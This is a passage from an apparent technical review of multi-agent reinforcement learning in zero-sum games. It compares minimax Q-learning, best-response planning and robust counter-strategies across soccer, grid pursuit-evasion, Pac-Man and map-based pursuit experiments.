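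But the counts respond more slowly as they grow. After 1,000 visits with the same frequencies, it would take 209 more visits to change the preferred move. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 would switch from the first move after four poor results, however long it had played before. Uther and Veloso's explanation is therefore most convincing for rarely visited states, which are common in a large game. If the opponent is likely to keep changing, a learner could give more weight to recent moves.

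Uther and Veloso expected opponent modelling to fail in Littman's challenger test because, like ordinary Q-learning, it always picks a single action. They did not include that test in their experiment.

Prioritised sweeping won between 84% and 94% of its games against the other three methods. Like Q-learning, it learns from the moves its opponent actually makes, but it uses the data much better. Uther and Veloso point out that in the first game, every update in the other methods replaces a zero with a zero until the final one, for the goal. Prioritised sweeping stores all the transitions and can carry the value of the goal back through them.

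Prioritised sweeping was allowed two updates per step, while Q-learning made one, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Efficient use of data mattered more in this tournament than the choice between minimax and a best response. Uther and Veloso mention a minimax version of prioritised sweeping, which would have helped separate the two effects, but their tables contain no results for it.

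Learning became faster still when experience in one state also updated estimates for similar states. If a player has the ball in midfield and the opponent is well behind, the opponent's exact position does not matter, but a player learning from a table must learn the value of each position separately. A version of prioritised sweeping that generalised across similar states won about 85% of its first 500 games against the ordinary version, and 73% of the next 500.

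### Games with a known value

Soccer tournaments rank players against each other but do not measure how far any of them is from minimax play. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, used games small enough to solve exactly. In a fixed-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so subtracting a constant from the rewards makes the game zero-sum without changing the best strategies.

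The tournaments compared minimax Q-learning, under the name FoeQ, with R-Max and WoLF. R-Max also aims for a minimax policy, while WoLF, from *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002), aims for a best response. The learners played themselves and each other for four million rounds and could keep learning throughout.

In the first game, an attacker tries to get past a defender to the far side of a 3×3 grid. The attacker earns 40 when it succeeds and 15 on every other step. It averages about 16.25 per step if both players move at random and 21.36 if both play minimax policies. When each of the three algorithms played against a copy of itself, the attacker's average came close to 21.36. With minimax Q-learning, the average was within 0.5 of that value after a million rounds and then improved very slowly.

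Against R-Max, the minimax Q-learning attacker did much worse. Its average rose quickly for the first 50,000 to 100,000 rounds, then fell back to about 17, barely above random play. Bab and Brafman attribute this to R-Max's early exploration. While R-Max was trying out moves, the attacker could score in ways that would fail against a good defence, so it learned misleading values. By the time R-Max defended well, the attacker was exploring little and its learning rates were too low to correct those values.

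The learned values also depended on the training opponent. For a defender in the starting position, the correct Q-value when both players stand still is 947. Minimax Q-learning reached this value when it trained against itself, but its estimate was only 265 after four million rounds against one version of R-Max. The convergence theorem requires the opponent to keep trying every move, and nothing ensured that an opponent with a different learning method would do so.

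R-Max was designed to find the same kind of policy and did well in these matches, so the minimax criterion did not cause minimax Q-learning's failure. The initial values probably contributed. Bab and Brafman started minimax Q-learning at zero, far below the correct values of around 1,000, so the learner undervalued unfamiliar moves and avoided them. They acknowledge that this may explain some of the poor results, but considered zero the most neutral choice for a learner that does not know the size of the rewards.

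The second game was designed to exploit this tendency. The field is five rows by two columns, and the reward for breaking through rises from 100 in the top row to 200 in the bottom row. A randomly exploring attacker tends to discover the smaller rewards first. When both players are in the middle row, each should always move down. After minimax Q-learning trained against itself, the attacker moved up 65% of the time and the defender 90%. Both learners had settled on the same mistake, and neither played in a way that would correct the other.

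In the third game, a tagger chases an escaper around a 2×4 grid with one corner missing and does best by trapping it in a dead end. Moves have random effects, which lead to situations that neither player chose. Minimax Q-learning did much better in this game and came close to the value of the game within 600,000 rounds of self-play, although it did worse than R-Max when the two played each other.

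WoLF was the most successful algorithm in matches between different learners. It also has a smaller table and needs no linear programs. Against R-Max, it usually earned more than the minimax value until R-Max had finished learning, because it could exploit R-Max's exploration. But when Bab and Brafman removed the intermediate rewards that had guided the attacker towards the bottom row in the second game, WoLF earned less than the minimax value as an attacker against R-Max.

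Bab and Brafman conclude that aiming for a best response works better than aiming for a minimax policy while both sides are still learning. They also describe how an opponent could defeat WoLF by playing a decoy policy until WoLF's learning slows, then switching to a best response. None of the algorithms in their tournament was designed to do this.

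## The pursuit experiment that compares the two directly

In the soccer tournaments, players could learn about their opponents only by playing them. Li and colleagues gave one set of pursuers advance knowledge of how the evader behaves, and compared them with pursuers that used minimax Q-learning. The informed pursuers caught the evader in every game, while the minimax pursuers caught it in fewer than half. However, the two sets also differed in what they could see and how they computed their moves, and this kind of evader suits planning.

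### Who knew what

Two pursuers start in one corner of a 10×10 grid and the evader starts in the opposite corner. At each step, all three move to a neighbouring square or stay still. The pursuers win if one of them gets within one square of the evader before it reaches its goal. The goal is seven squares along an edge from the pursuers' corner, and the evader needs at least 11 steps to get there. The pursuers receive −1 for every step and −100 if the evader reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted.

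The evader steps towards its goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise picks a move at random. Its choice depends only on its own position, so it never reacts to the pursuers.

The main comparison covers 100 games for each of three kinds of pursuer. The first kind, the chaser, always steps closer to the evader, the second follows a policy from minimax Q-learning, and the third plans against the evader's true policy.

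| Pursuers | Evader's location | Its goal | Its policy | Share caught | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | exact | unknown | unknown | 0.72 | 11.08 |
| Minimax Q-learning | exact | known | unknown | 0.43 | 12.28 |
| Planners | up to two squares away, plus tips | known | known | 1.00 | 10.24 |

With 100 games, the standard errors of the first two capture rates are about 0.05, so chance does not explain these differences. The times are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues define them as the length of the game in one place and as the time of capture in another. Under the second definition, the averages cover only the games that ended in capture (72, 43 and 100) and leave out the pursuers' worst results.

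The average return, roughly estimated from capture rates and times, is about −11 for the planners, −40 for the chasers and −70 for the minimax pursuers. Almost all of the difference comes from the penalty for letting the evader through.

Because everyone moves at the same time, the chasers can lose an evader even when they know exactly where it is. Suppose the evader is one row below a chaser and one column to its right, and wants to go up. If the chaser steps down while the evader steps up, they are still diagonal neighbours, but the evader has got past. The chaser is no faster, so it can catch up only when the evader makes a random move.

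### How the planners choose a move

The search for nuclear materials motivated Li and colleagues' work. They chose not to compute an equilibrium because there may be several and because an equilibrium policy does not exploit opponents who deviate from it. They expect many real evaders to follow a fixed plan or a rule of thumb, or to act erratically. The first reason is weak in a zero-sum game, where every minimax policy gives the same guarantee. The second is the usual argument for modelling the opponent.

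Their method is a form of Thompson sampling, which *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes as a way to balance using current knowledge against gathering information that may help later. The decision-maker keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the world, draws one at random according to these probabilities, and acts as if it were true. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) applies this to poker by drawing an opponent strategy and playing a best response to it. This explores more than always responding to the most probable strategy, because every strategy that is still possible has some chance of being drawn.

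In the pursuit problem, the hypotheses are candidate policies for the evader. Each consists of a goal and a drift, which is the probability of deliberately stepping towards that goal. The pursuers begin with a prior probability ρ(σ) for each candidate σ, and update it with everything they have observed:

p(σ | history) ∝ ρ(σ) × Π P(evader in Dᵢ | earlier history, σ), multiplied over the steps i so far

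Dᵢ is the set of squares where the evader could be at step i, given what the pursuers saw, any tip from an informant, and the fact that the game has not ended. A candidate gains weight when it predicted that the evader would be in this set.

Even an empty search is evidence about the evader's policy. Suppose two candidate policies are equally likely at first, one heading north and one heading west. The pursuers inspect some squares where the evader would be with probability 0.6 under the north policy and 0.1 under the west policy. They see nobody, which had probability 0.4 under the north policy and 0.9 under the west policy, so the probability of the west policy rises to 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. If a tip then places the evader in a region where it would be with probability 0.3 under the north policy and 0.8 under the west policy, the probability of the west policy rises to 0.86.

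At every step, the pursuers go through the following procedure:

1. Update the probability of each candidate policy, and the evader's likely positions under each.
2. Discard improbable candidates and draw one of the rest at random.
3. Take the evader's most likely square under that candidate.
4. Simulate the game from there for every sequence of pursuer moves over the next n steps, continuing with a simple heuristic until the game ends.
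5. Make the first move of the sequence with the best average result.

The pursuers discard improbable candidates to avoid disastrous moves based on a far-fetched hypothesis. The experiments use a truncation coefficient of 0.9, but the paper does not define how the coefficient determines which candidates to drop. The heuristic in the fourth step sends the pursuers towards the squares the evader is most likely to occupy next. With n = 0, they use only this heuristic. With n = 2, two pursuers with five possible moves each have 625 sequences to simulate.

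Starting every simulation from one square saves computation but ignores the rest of the belief about the evader's location. The method therefore approximates planning over beliefs, and does not account for the value of a move that would reveal where the evader is.

### Several candidates, and the wrong ones

The planners with the perfect capture rate had only one candidate policy for the evader, the true one, so they didn't have to infer how it acts. In other runs, the pursuers started with four equally likely candidates, one for each combination of two goals and two drifts. Li and colleagues also repeated the planning runs on a 20×20 grid, with 50 games each.

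| Candidates | Look-ahead n | Caught, 10×10 | Mean time, 10×10 | Caught, 20×20 | Mean time, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy only | 2 | 1.00 | 10.24 | 1.00 | 21.60 |
| Four, including the true one | 0 | 0.81 | 11.21 | 0.84 | 24.30 |
| Four, including the true one | 1 | 0.89 | 10.71 | 0.90 | 23.22 |
| Four, including the true one | 2 | 0.95 | 10.66 | 0.92 | 23.21 |
| Four, without the true one | 2 | 0.89 | 10.73 | 0.84 | 24.23 |

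On the small grid, planners with two steps of look-ahead made five fewer captures in 100 games when they had to identify the evader's policy than when they knew it. Without look-ahead they made 14 fewer captures than with two steps, so a good part of their success depends on simulating the evader's next moves. They also got better at identifying the policy during a game, with the share of draws that picked the true candidate rising towards 1.

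Choosing the candidate at random may contribute little, because Li and colleagues report that always planning against the most probable candidate also works well in many settings.

The last row seems to show that the method tolerates a model that is not very wrong. On the small grid, one candidate goal was the square next to the true one, and the candidate drifts were 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 0.75. On the large grid, the nearer candidate goal was two squares from the true one, and the drifts were 0.5 and 0.9. All the candidates were evaders that drift towards a fixed goal and ignore the pursuers, so the runs tested errors in the model's parameters but not in its form.

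Another test varied how far the pursuers could see, with two candidate goals, a known drift and one step of look-ahead. The pursuers caught 90% of evaders when they could see two squares away and 71% when they could see one. Seeing one square away doesn't help them find a free evader, because an evader that close is already caught. So the pursuers with one-square vision had only their model and the tips, but they did about as well as the chasers, who always knew the evader's exact location.

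It is unclear how much the tips helped the planners. A tip reveals which quarter of the grid the evader is in, and the text describes tips as occasional. A tip arrives at step t if the sum of t random numbers, drawn from an exponential distribution with parameter 0.3, exceeds t. If 0.3 is the rate of the distribution, the pursuers receive a tip with probability 0.74 on the first step and above 0.99 by the tenth, so the planners were well informed about the evader's location. If 0.3 is the mean, the probability is below 0.04 at every step, so the planners had almost no help from tips.

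### The Pac-Man test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on Pac-Man, a game in which four ghosts chase a player through a maze while it eats dots. Their Pac-Man fled any ghost within a certain distance and otherwise went for the nearest dot. The ghosts considered three candidate policies for Pac-Man: moving randomly, fleeing nearby ghosts but otherwise moving randomly, and fleeing nearby ghosts but otherwise heading for the nearest dot only 80% of the time. The true policy was not among them, although the third was close. The ghosts had limited sight but learned Pac-Man's position whenever it ate a dot.

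Over 50 games, the planning ghosts took 127 steps on average to catch Pac-Man, compared with 131 for ghosts that knew its exact position and simply chased it. Pac-Man scored an average of 874 against the planning ghosts and 900 against the chasing ghosts. Li and colleagues call the planning ghosts' performance slightly better than the benchmark, but the standard errors of the two times are 8 and 10 steps, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

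This is their only test with an evader that responds to its pursuers, and it doesn't show the clear advantage seen on the grid. Pac-Man still reacts by a fixed rule that two of the candidates include, so the planners could predict its reactions. The test also has no minimax pursuers, perhaps because five players in a maze would need a far larger table.

### What else differed between the pursuers

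The planners had the evader's policy and used simulation, while the minimax pursuers had the evader's exact location and used a learned table. A cleaner comparison would give both kinds of pursuer the evader's exact location and compute both policies exactly.

Minimax can at most match a best response to a fixed evader, so the outcome of that comparison was partly known in advance. The experiment could only measure the size of the planners' advantage against this particular evader, and the result depends on how well the minimax pursuers had learned. It did not test the risk of planning, because the evader never departed from its policy to exploit the planners.

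Li and colleagues write that all ten planning runs did better than both baselines, but five of these runs were on the 20×20 grid, which had no baselines. On the small grid, the planners without look-ahead took slightly longer than the chasers (11.21 steps against 11.08). That difference is about half its standard error and could be chance, as could the planners' higher capture rate (0.81 against 0.72). The evidence for an advantage over the chasers comes from the runs with look-ahead.

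### No adversarial evader

An evader that knew about the planners could exploit how they learn. The update gives old and new observations equal weight, so the evader could behave like one candidate for most of the game and then head for a different goal. It could also wait in a corner, which is improbable but possible under every candidate. The pursuers would then keep shifting their search towards the goals, and might leave a path open.

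The method had no guarantee against such behaviour. In *Pursuit-Evasion*, a short article for his research group, Li (2019) wrote that theoretical results were still in progress. Later that year, *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (Li and Laber, 2019) proved how fast a related method learns the transition function, or rules, of an unknown environment, and extended the result to Markov games. In that extension, the uncertainty is about the transition function and the players respond with equilibrium policies, so the theorem does not cover drawing an opponent's policy and playing a best response to it.

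Thompson sampling can guarantee performance against every opponent if the player samples possible games instead of possible opponents. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a player that draws a possible game before each episode and follows a minimax policy for it. They measure regret, the total by which the player's rewards fall short of the value of the true game. Whatever the opponent does, expected regret after K episodes grows at most in proportion to √(K log K), so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

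Yueh and colleagues tested this player as the prey on a 3×3 grid, where it was rewarded for keeping its distance from a predator. One predator estimated the rules and the prey's policy from past frequencies and played a best response to those estimates. It did worse than a predator that used the same sampling method as the prey and one that knew the game and played its minimax policy.

In this test, a learned best response lost to minimax play, the reverse of Li and colleagues' result. One difference is that the prey kept changing its policy as it learned. But Yueh and colleagues suspect that the best-responding predator had not learned the rules of the game well, so its opponent model may not be why it failed.

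### Caution or incomplete learning

The minimax pursuers might have done so badly because a correct minimax policy guards against clever evaders, which can make it less effective against the simple one they faced. Or they might not have learned a minimax policy at all. The rules of the game are simple enough to show that the first reason cannot be the whole explanation.

With full sight, the two pursuers can always catch the evader within 25 steps, before it reaches the goal. Number the rows from the pursuers' edge that contains the goal. The first pursuer runs along this edge until it is at most one column from the evader, and the second runs along the adjoining edge until it is at most one row from it. This takes at most eight steps, and the evader needs nine to reach the first pursuer's edge. From then on, they follow two rules:

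- If the first pursuer is in the evader's column, it steps towards the evader. Otherwise it steps sideways into the column where the evader is now.
- The second pursuer does the same with rows and columns exchanged.

The evader cannot get past the first pursuer's row, because trying brings it within one square of that pursuer. Whenever the evader does not move sideways, the first pursuer ends up in the evader's column and advances a row on the next step. Whenever the evader does not move up or down, the second pursuer advances a column. Every move therefore lets at least one pursuer advance, and each has room for only eight advances. Allowing for one step before the first certain advance, the chase lasts at most 8 + 1 + 16 = 25 steps.

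This strategy guarantees a return of at least −26, so a minimax policy must average at least −26 against every evader. The minimax pursuers averaged about −70 against an evader that was not trying to avoid them. Pursuers lose at least 111 points when the evader escapes and at least 9 when they capture it, so a policy that averages −26 or better can allow an escape in at most one game in six, but the minimax pursuers allowed one in 57 games out of 100.

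So if the pursuers were trained with the paper's rewards, they had not learned a minimax policy. Caution might explain a capture rate somewhat below 1.00, but not one as low as 0.43.

Incomplete learning is plausible because the problem is so large. Three players on 100 squares can be arranged in 10⁶ ways, and with five moves each they have 125 joint moves, so a full table has about 1.25 × 10⁸ entries, roughly 6,600 times as many as Littman's soccer table. Giving each entry as many updates as Littman's minimax learners had would take 6.6 billion steps, and even his policies fell short of minimax play.

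Li and colleagues do not say how long they trained the minimax pursuers, against which evader, or with what learning rate. They also do not say whether they used a full table. A smaller table, perhaps with a separate learner for each pursuer, would fill faster but could prevent the two from coordinating. Laber, one of the paper's four authors, lists it in a CV as a workshop contribution, which may explain why it gives so little detail about a baseline.

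The missing discount factor is another possible cause, because the general convergence theorem for minimax Q-learning does not cover undiscounted games that can go on indefinitely.

Two comparisons would measure how much each explanation contributes. Both require solving the game exactly by value iteration and having the resulting minimax pursuers play against the drifting evader. Their shortfall against a best response that also has full sight would show how much the pursuers lose by being cautious. The difference between their results and those of the trained pursuers would come from faulty learning. Each sweep of value iteration requires solving a million small linear programs, which is demanding but feasible, and the symmetry between the two pursuers halves the work.

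The second calculation is to freeze the trained pursuers and find the evader that does best against them. With the pursuers fixed, the evader faces a decision process with a million states and five actions. An average below −26 for the pursuers against this evader would confirm that they are exploitable, whatever rewards they were trained with.

The planners need a similar test, since the experiment never matched them against an opponent chosen to exploit them. Finding their worst opponent exactly would be much harder, because their moves depend on the whole history of the game. But one could train an evader against them by Q-learning, as Littman did with his challengers, and measure how far their capture rate falls from 1.00.

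## Other studies of pursuit and evasion

Like Li and colleagues' work, some other pursuit studies test their policies only against simple opponents, while others train a new opponent against the finished policy. This choice can greatly change the results.

### Learned minimax policies

*Min-Max Q-Learning for Multi-Player Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Selvakumar and Bakolas, 2020) trains the evader instead of the pursuers. The evader has to reach a target on a plane before any pursuer captures it by getting within a small distance. All players see each other, but only the evader knows where the target is.

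Positions on a plane are continuous, so a table of states is impractical. Selvakumar and Bakolas describe each situation by the time the evader needs to reach the target and by three capture times, each relative to that time. The capture times are how long the evader would last if it fled from the nearest pursuer, headed for the widest gap between pursuers, or went straight to the target. The description has the same length for any number of pursuers.

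The evader chooses between these three manoeuvres and a fourth, moving at right angles to the line between it and the nearest pursuer. The pursuers choose as a team between sending only the nearest one (relay pursuit) and all chasing at once. The Q-value of each pair of actions is a weighted sum of the three relative capture times after the move and a measure of how directly the evader is heading for the target, so the algorithm learns only four weights. At each step, the evader solves a matrix game with two rows and four columns.

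Training consisted of 2,000 games against three pursuers. In the tests there were four or five, and they always used relay pursuit. The learned evader was compared with two others that solved matrix games with hand-designed payoffs. Against five slightly faster pursuers, all three reached the target in 10% to 11% of about 1,000 games, and the differences could be chance. These are the results against four pursuers of the same speed as the evader:

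| Evader's payoffs | Caught | Reached target | Neither in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.92% | 87.51% | 9.57% |
| Hand-designed, one row per pursuer | 9.55% | 90.45% | 0% |
| Hand-designed, same actions as the learned version | 7.36% | 92.64% | 0% |

The learned evader reached the target least often, although Selvakumar and Bakolas write that it was better at both avoiding capture and reaching the target. If reaching the target scores 1 and being caught scores −1, as in training, the three evaders average 0.85, 0.81 and 0.85. Learning therefore brought no clear gain over hand-designed payoffs with the same actions.

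The matrix game also protects the evader only against pursuers that use one of the two team strategies, and the tests used only one of those. Selvakumar and Bakolas point out that training against relay pursuit alone would have reduced the problem to a Markov decision process. A comparison with an evader trained that way would have shown how much preparing for both strategies hurts the evader against relay pursuit and helps it against the other strategy.

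Paczolay and Harmati (2021), in *A Simplified Pursuit-evasion Game with Reinforcement Learning*, train three pursuers that must also avoid colliding with each other. The four players can be arranged on the 25-square grid in 25⁴ = 390,625 ways. If a central controller moves all three pursuers, it has 4³ = 64 joint moves against the evader's 4, so minimax Q-learning needs a table of 390,625 × 64 × 4 = 100 million entries.

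In a second version, each pursuer chooses its own move by combining two policies. One comes from minimax Q-learning against the evader. The other comes from Nash-Q, a method for games in which the players' interests may partly coincide, and helps the pursuer avoid colliding with the others. Combining the policies loses the minimax guarantee, because the Nash-Q policy may do badly against a clever evader.

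The central controller learned to catch the evader in fewer steps. The separate pursuers did not become much faster, but their collisions fell by at least half. Paczolay and Harmati tested both versions only against evaders that moved at random or fled by a fixed rule, and did not compare them with another learning method, so the results do not show that using minimax helped.

In two sample games, a single pursuer drove the fleeing evader to a wall, while several pursuers closed in together on the evader that moved randomly. Paczolay and Harmati see this difference as a response to the evader's policy. A fully trained minimax learner would not adjust to the evader's policy, but the pursuers could have behaved differently because the two games passed through different states.

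### Solving a pursuit game backwards

If the map is small enough, the pursuers do not need to learn. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from captures to find how quickly the pursuers can force a capture from any position. The map is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and each player moves to a neighbouring node or stays put. The pursuers win when one of them is next to the evader. There are no exits, so the evader only tries to delay capture.

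The algorithm gives each arrangement of the players a number D:

1. Set D = 0 wherever the pursuers have already won.
2. Find arrangements in which the pursuers have a move that leads to a numbered arrangement whatever the evader does. Set D to one more than the highest number the evader can reach after the pursuers' best move.
3. Repeat until no more arrangements qualify, and set D = ∞ for the rest.

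For example, suppose one pursuer chases an evader in a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5, and the evader is in square 5. If the pursuer is in square 3, it steps to 4 and wins whatever the evader does, so D = 1. From square 2 it steps to 3, and the evader's best reply is to stay in 5, so D = 2. From square 1, D = 3.

The algorithm processes each arrangement only once and needs no linear programs. With two pursuers and 500 nodes, there are 125 million arrangements, and the calculation takes about ten seconds.

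However, it considers only deterministic moves, which can be a serious limitation when players move simultaneously. Bend the corridor into a ring, so that squares 5 and 1 are neighbours, and put the pursuer in 1 and the evader in 3. These are the possible outcomes of one step:

| Pursuer's move | Evader goes to 2 | Evader stays in 3 | Evader goes to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2 | caught | caught | free |
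| Stays in 1 | caught | free | free |
| To 5 | free | free | caught |

For every move of the pursuer, the evader has a reply that keeps it free, so D = ∞. But if the pursuer tosses a coin to choose between squares 2 and 5, it catches the evader with probability 1/2 whatever the evader does. If the evader stays free, the two are again two squares apart and the pursuer can toss the coin again, so capture takes two steps on average.

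Lu and colleagues prove that the policies derived from D are minimax policies if the game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. *R2PS* drops this condition and proves that D is correct when the evader sees the pursuers' move before choosing its own. A finite D is still a guarantee in the simultaneous game, because an evader with less information cannot avoid capture for longer. However, random moves might shorten the chase.

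Working backwards can also produce a best response to a known evader. If the evader's policy is deterministic, the planner replaces the worst reply in the second step with the reply this evader would make. On the ring, an evader that always runs clockwise, from 3 to 4, loses in one step to a pursuer that goes the other way round to 5. The same move does not catch an evader that stays at 3 or turns back.

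### Learners trained against exact evaders

The table of D-values is valid for only one map, so a blocked street requires a new calculation, which takes hours with three pursuers and 500 nodes. Lu and colleagues therefore train a neural network on 152 maps so that it can play on a new map without further training. On each training map, the network plays against the evader derived from D, and training also encourages it to copy the moves of the pursuers derived from D. Below, "exact" refers to the policies derived from D, although a random policy would do better on some maps.

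The test maps were a 10×10 grid, the board of the game *Scotland Yard* and eight street maps, with 500 games of up to 128 steps on each. Two exact pursuers always caught the exact evader. Pursuers controlled by the network caught it in 60% to 100% of games, depending on the map. Pursuers that took the shortest path towards the evader caught it in every game on the grid, in 81% of games on the map around the Eiffel Tower, and in no more than 17% on any other map.

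Lu and colleagues also trained new evaders against the finished network for 20,000 games per map. The network still caught them in 56% to 100% of games. On six of the ten maps, it caught them slightly more often than it caught the exact evader, so the new evaders had probably not found the best response. Lu and colleagues say that such evaders were hard to train, possibly because the network plays well. The capture rates are therefore upper estimates of the network's capture rate against its worst opponent. That opponent could be computed exactly, as in Li and colleagues' game, although a 200-node map has about eight million states.

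On one densely connected artificial map, two exact pursuers could not guarantee capture and caught the exact evader in 10% of games, while the network caught it in 44%. Lu and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to its random moves. As on the ring, D = ∞ means only that no deterministic policy can force a capture.

Lu and colleagues have no exact method for maps with exits, so they use a rule of thumb for both sides. A pursuer can block an exit if it is at least as close to the exit as the evader is, and the rule assigns pursuers to as many of the nearest exits as they can block.

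With five pursuers and eight exits, the network trained on this rule succeeded in about 64% of games on the grid and 65% on the *Scotland Yard* map. This matched or beat Grasper, an earlier method that assumes the evader takes the shortest path to its chosen exit. However, the starting positions in the two sets of tests were chosen slightly differently.

### When the pursuers lose sight of the evader

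*R2PS* studies pursuers that can lose sight of the evader. Its policy has two versions, one that prepares for the worst of the evader's possible positions and one that averages over a belief about where the evader is. Both versions use the same D-values. In the tests, two pursuers can see only two steps away, while the evader sees everything, including the pursuers' current move.

The first version succeeded in an average of 47% of games over the ten maps against the exact evader that moves second, and the second version succeeded in 70%. Pursuers that prepare for the worst possible position may stop moving, because some possible position is always far away.

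This is not evidence against the minimax criterion, because the first version is not a true minimax policy. It assumes the pursuers will see everything again after the next step, so it does not plan how to search. The limited view was the main obstacle for the second version too. When *R2PS* let the pursuers see six steps away, they caught the evader in every game on all ten maps.

An evader that knows the pursuers' current move is also much harder to catch. On the grid, simple chasers always caught Lu and colleagues' exact evader but never caught the evader that moves second, even though they could see it throughout. The starting distances differed slightly between the two studies, but that is very unlikely to explain the opposite results.

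*R2PS* then trained a network on 300 other maps against the evader that moves second. The table gives the share of games in which the network's pursuers caught each evader. In the last column, the pursuers know the policy of the evader in the column before it.

| Map | Exact evader, simultaneous moves | Exact evader, moving second | Evader trained against the network | Same trained evader, policy known |
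|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Scotland Yard* | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Times Square | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| The Bund | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Average of all ten maps | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Unlike in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the trained evaders were much more successful than the exact ones. This is probably because the exact evader is optimal only against pursuers that can see it, so it has no reason to hide or mislead. An evader trained against pursuers with limited sight can learn to do both. At Times Square, testing against only the exact evader would have suggested a capture rate of 95%, but a harder opponent reduces it to 27%.

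*R2PS* calls the network's policy robust in the worst case because it caught the trained evaders in more than half of games on five of the ten maps. On the other five, the evaders escaped in at least 69% of games. The policy also did much better than PSRO, a general method that builds up a collection of policies by repeatedly training best responses. Even after training on the test maps, PSRO pursuers caught the exact evader that moves second in only 19% of games on average. Neither comparison measures exploitability, because nobody has computed the value of the game with limited sight, and even the best possible pursuers might often fail on the harder maps.

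The last column shows the effect of using the evader's true policy to estimate where the evader is. Replacing the default assumption of random movement with the true policy raised the average capture rate from 0.50 to 0.65, with no change to the network. The pursuers did not use the policy to plan a best response. Updating the position estimate only every third step reduced the capture rate to 0.22.

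The evader had trained against pursuers that assumed it would move randomly, and it did not retrain after they learned its policy. The improvement therefore shows the benefit of knowing a fixed policy. An evader trained against the better-informed pursuers might reduce the improvement.

### Calculating what a hidden evader would do

Horák and Bošanský derive a hidden evader's movements from the game itself rather than assuming that it moves at random. They let the evader see the pursuer's position, though not its current move, because a pursuer usually does not know what its opponent can see, and a guarantee against this evader also holds against any evader that sees less.

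The pursuer receives γᵗ for a capture after t steps. If it is at p with belief b about the evader's position, and has not caught the evader yet, the value of the game satisfies

V(p, b) = γ max over π of min over σ of Σ π(p′) V(p′, b_σ), summed over the pursuer's next positions p′.

Here π gives the probabilities of the pursuer's next positions, and σ gives the probabilities of the evader's moves from each square it might occupy. The new belief b_σ is the old belief moved forward according to σ, and any part of it on the pursuer's square counts as a capture worth 1. The evader's policy thus affects both where the evader goes and what the pursuer should believe, and the equation solves for both together.

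As in a POMDP, the value of a fixed plan is an average weighted by the pursuer's belief, but here the payoffs being averaged are guaranteed ones. The evader knows its own position and chooses its best reply from there, so the plan guarantees the pursuer one payoff for each starting square. If a plan guarantees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 against evaders in three squares, and the pursuer gives these squares probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the plan is worth 0.69. The guarantees hold even if the evader does not follow σ, because each is calculated against the most damaging reply.

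Value iteration converges as fast as it does in fully observable games, but the number of plans to compare can grow quickly with each sweep. Horák and Bošanský report no experiments and present the method as a first step towards algorithms for larger problems.

### Planning against a fixed evader

In Hershkovich and colleagues' problem, the evader is faster than the pursuer but has no sensors, so it chooses its whole route before it starts. The pursuer always sees the evader and has a list of the evader's possible routes and the probability of each.

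The pursuer also has to remember which routes are still possible, because two routes may pass through the same place and then separate, so the evader's current position is not always enough to predict its next one. Suppose three routes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the evader's movements rule out the first, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The pursuer's own movements do not affect these probabilities, because the evader does not react to them.

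A route that drops out never returns, so the number of different sets of remaining routes is at most twice the number of routes. The problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process whose state contains the pursuer's position and velocity, the time, and the set of remaining routes.

Hershkovich and colleagues solve it with real-time dynamic programming, which simulates games from the starting position and updates only the states it visits. The pursuer plans in long stretches at constant velocity when the players are far apart, and one step at a time when they are close. With this shortcut and better initial estimates, the method can handle three-dimensional grids of 550 × 200 × 50 cells and up to 60 routes in less than two minutes. Without them, it could not handle grids larger than 30 × 30 × 5.

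Knowing the routes leaves the planner much less to compute, because it can ignore every place the evader will not visit. By comparison, Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes over two minutes with 1,000 nodes, although it also has to plan for two pursuers and consider every possible reply.

An evader without sensors cannot adapt during the chase, so the main risk is that the list of routes or their probabilities are wrong. Wrong probabilities are less dangerous here than in a model that predicts each move separately, because the evader chooses its route only once and the error does not build up during the game. The expected return of a pursuit policy is an average over the routes, so shifting a share δ of the probability between routes changes it by at most δ times the range of possible returns. An error of 5% therefore changes the expected return by at most 5% of that range, compared with up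 to 34% for an error of the same size at every step with γ = 0.9.

A missing route is more serious because if the evader takes it, its movements eventually rule out every listed route, and the model no longer predicts anything. For the listed routes, the planner can check its risk by simulating the finished policy against each one and finding the lowest return. This takes at most 60 simulations in the largest problems.

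## Methods that exploit an opponent and limit the worst case

Simulating a finished pursuit policy reveals its risks only after the planner has chosen it. A planner can instead include the worst case in its objective, giving up some reward against the expected opponent for a higher guaranteed reward.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, assume that the opponent follows a model σ with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. The player then chooses the policy that attains

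max over π of [p U(π, σ) + (1 − p) min over σ′ of U(π, σ′)].

They call the solution a restricted Nash response. Setting p = 0 gives a minimax policy, and p = 1 gives a best response to the model. Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens in between. If the model is an opponent that always plays rock, the solutions are:

| p | Policy | Reward if opponent plays rock | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
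| Below 1/3 | All three actions equally | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

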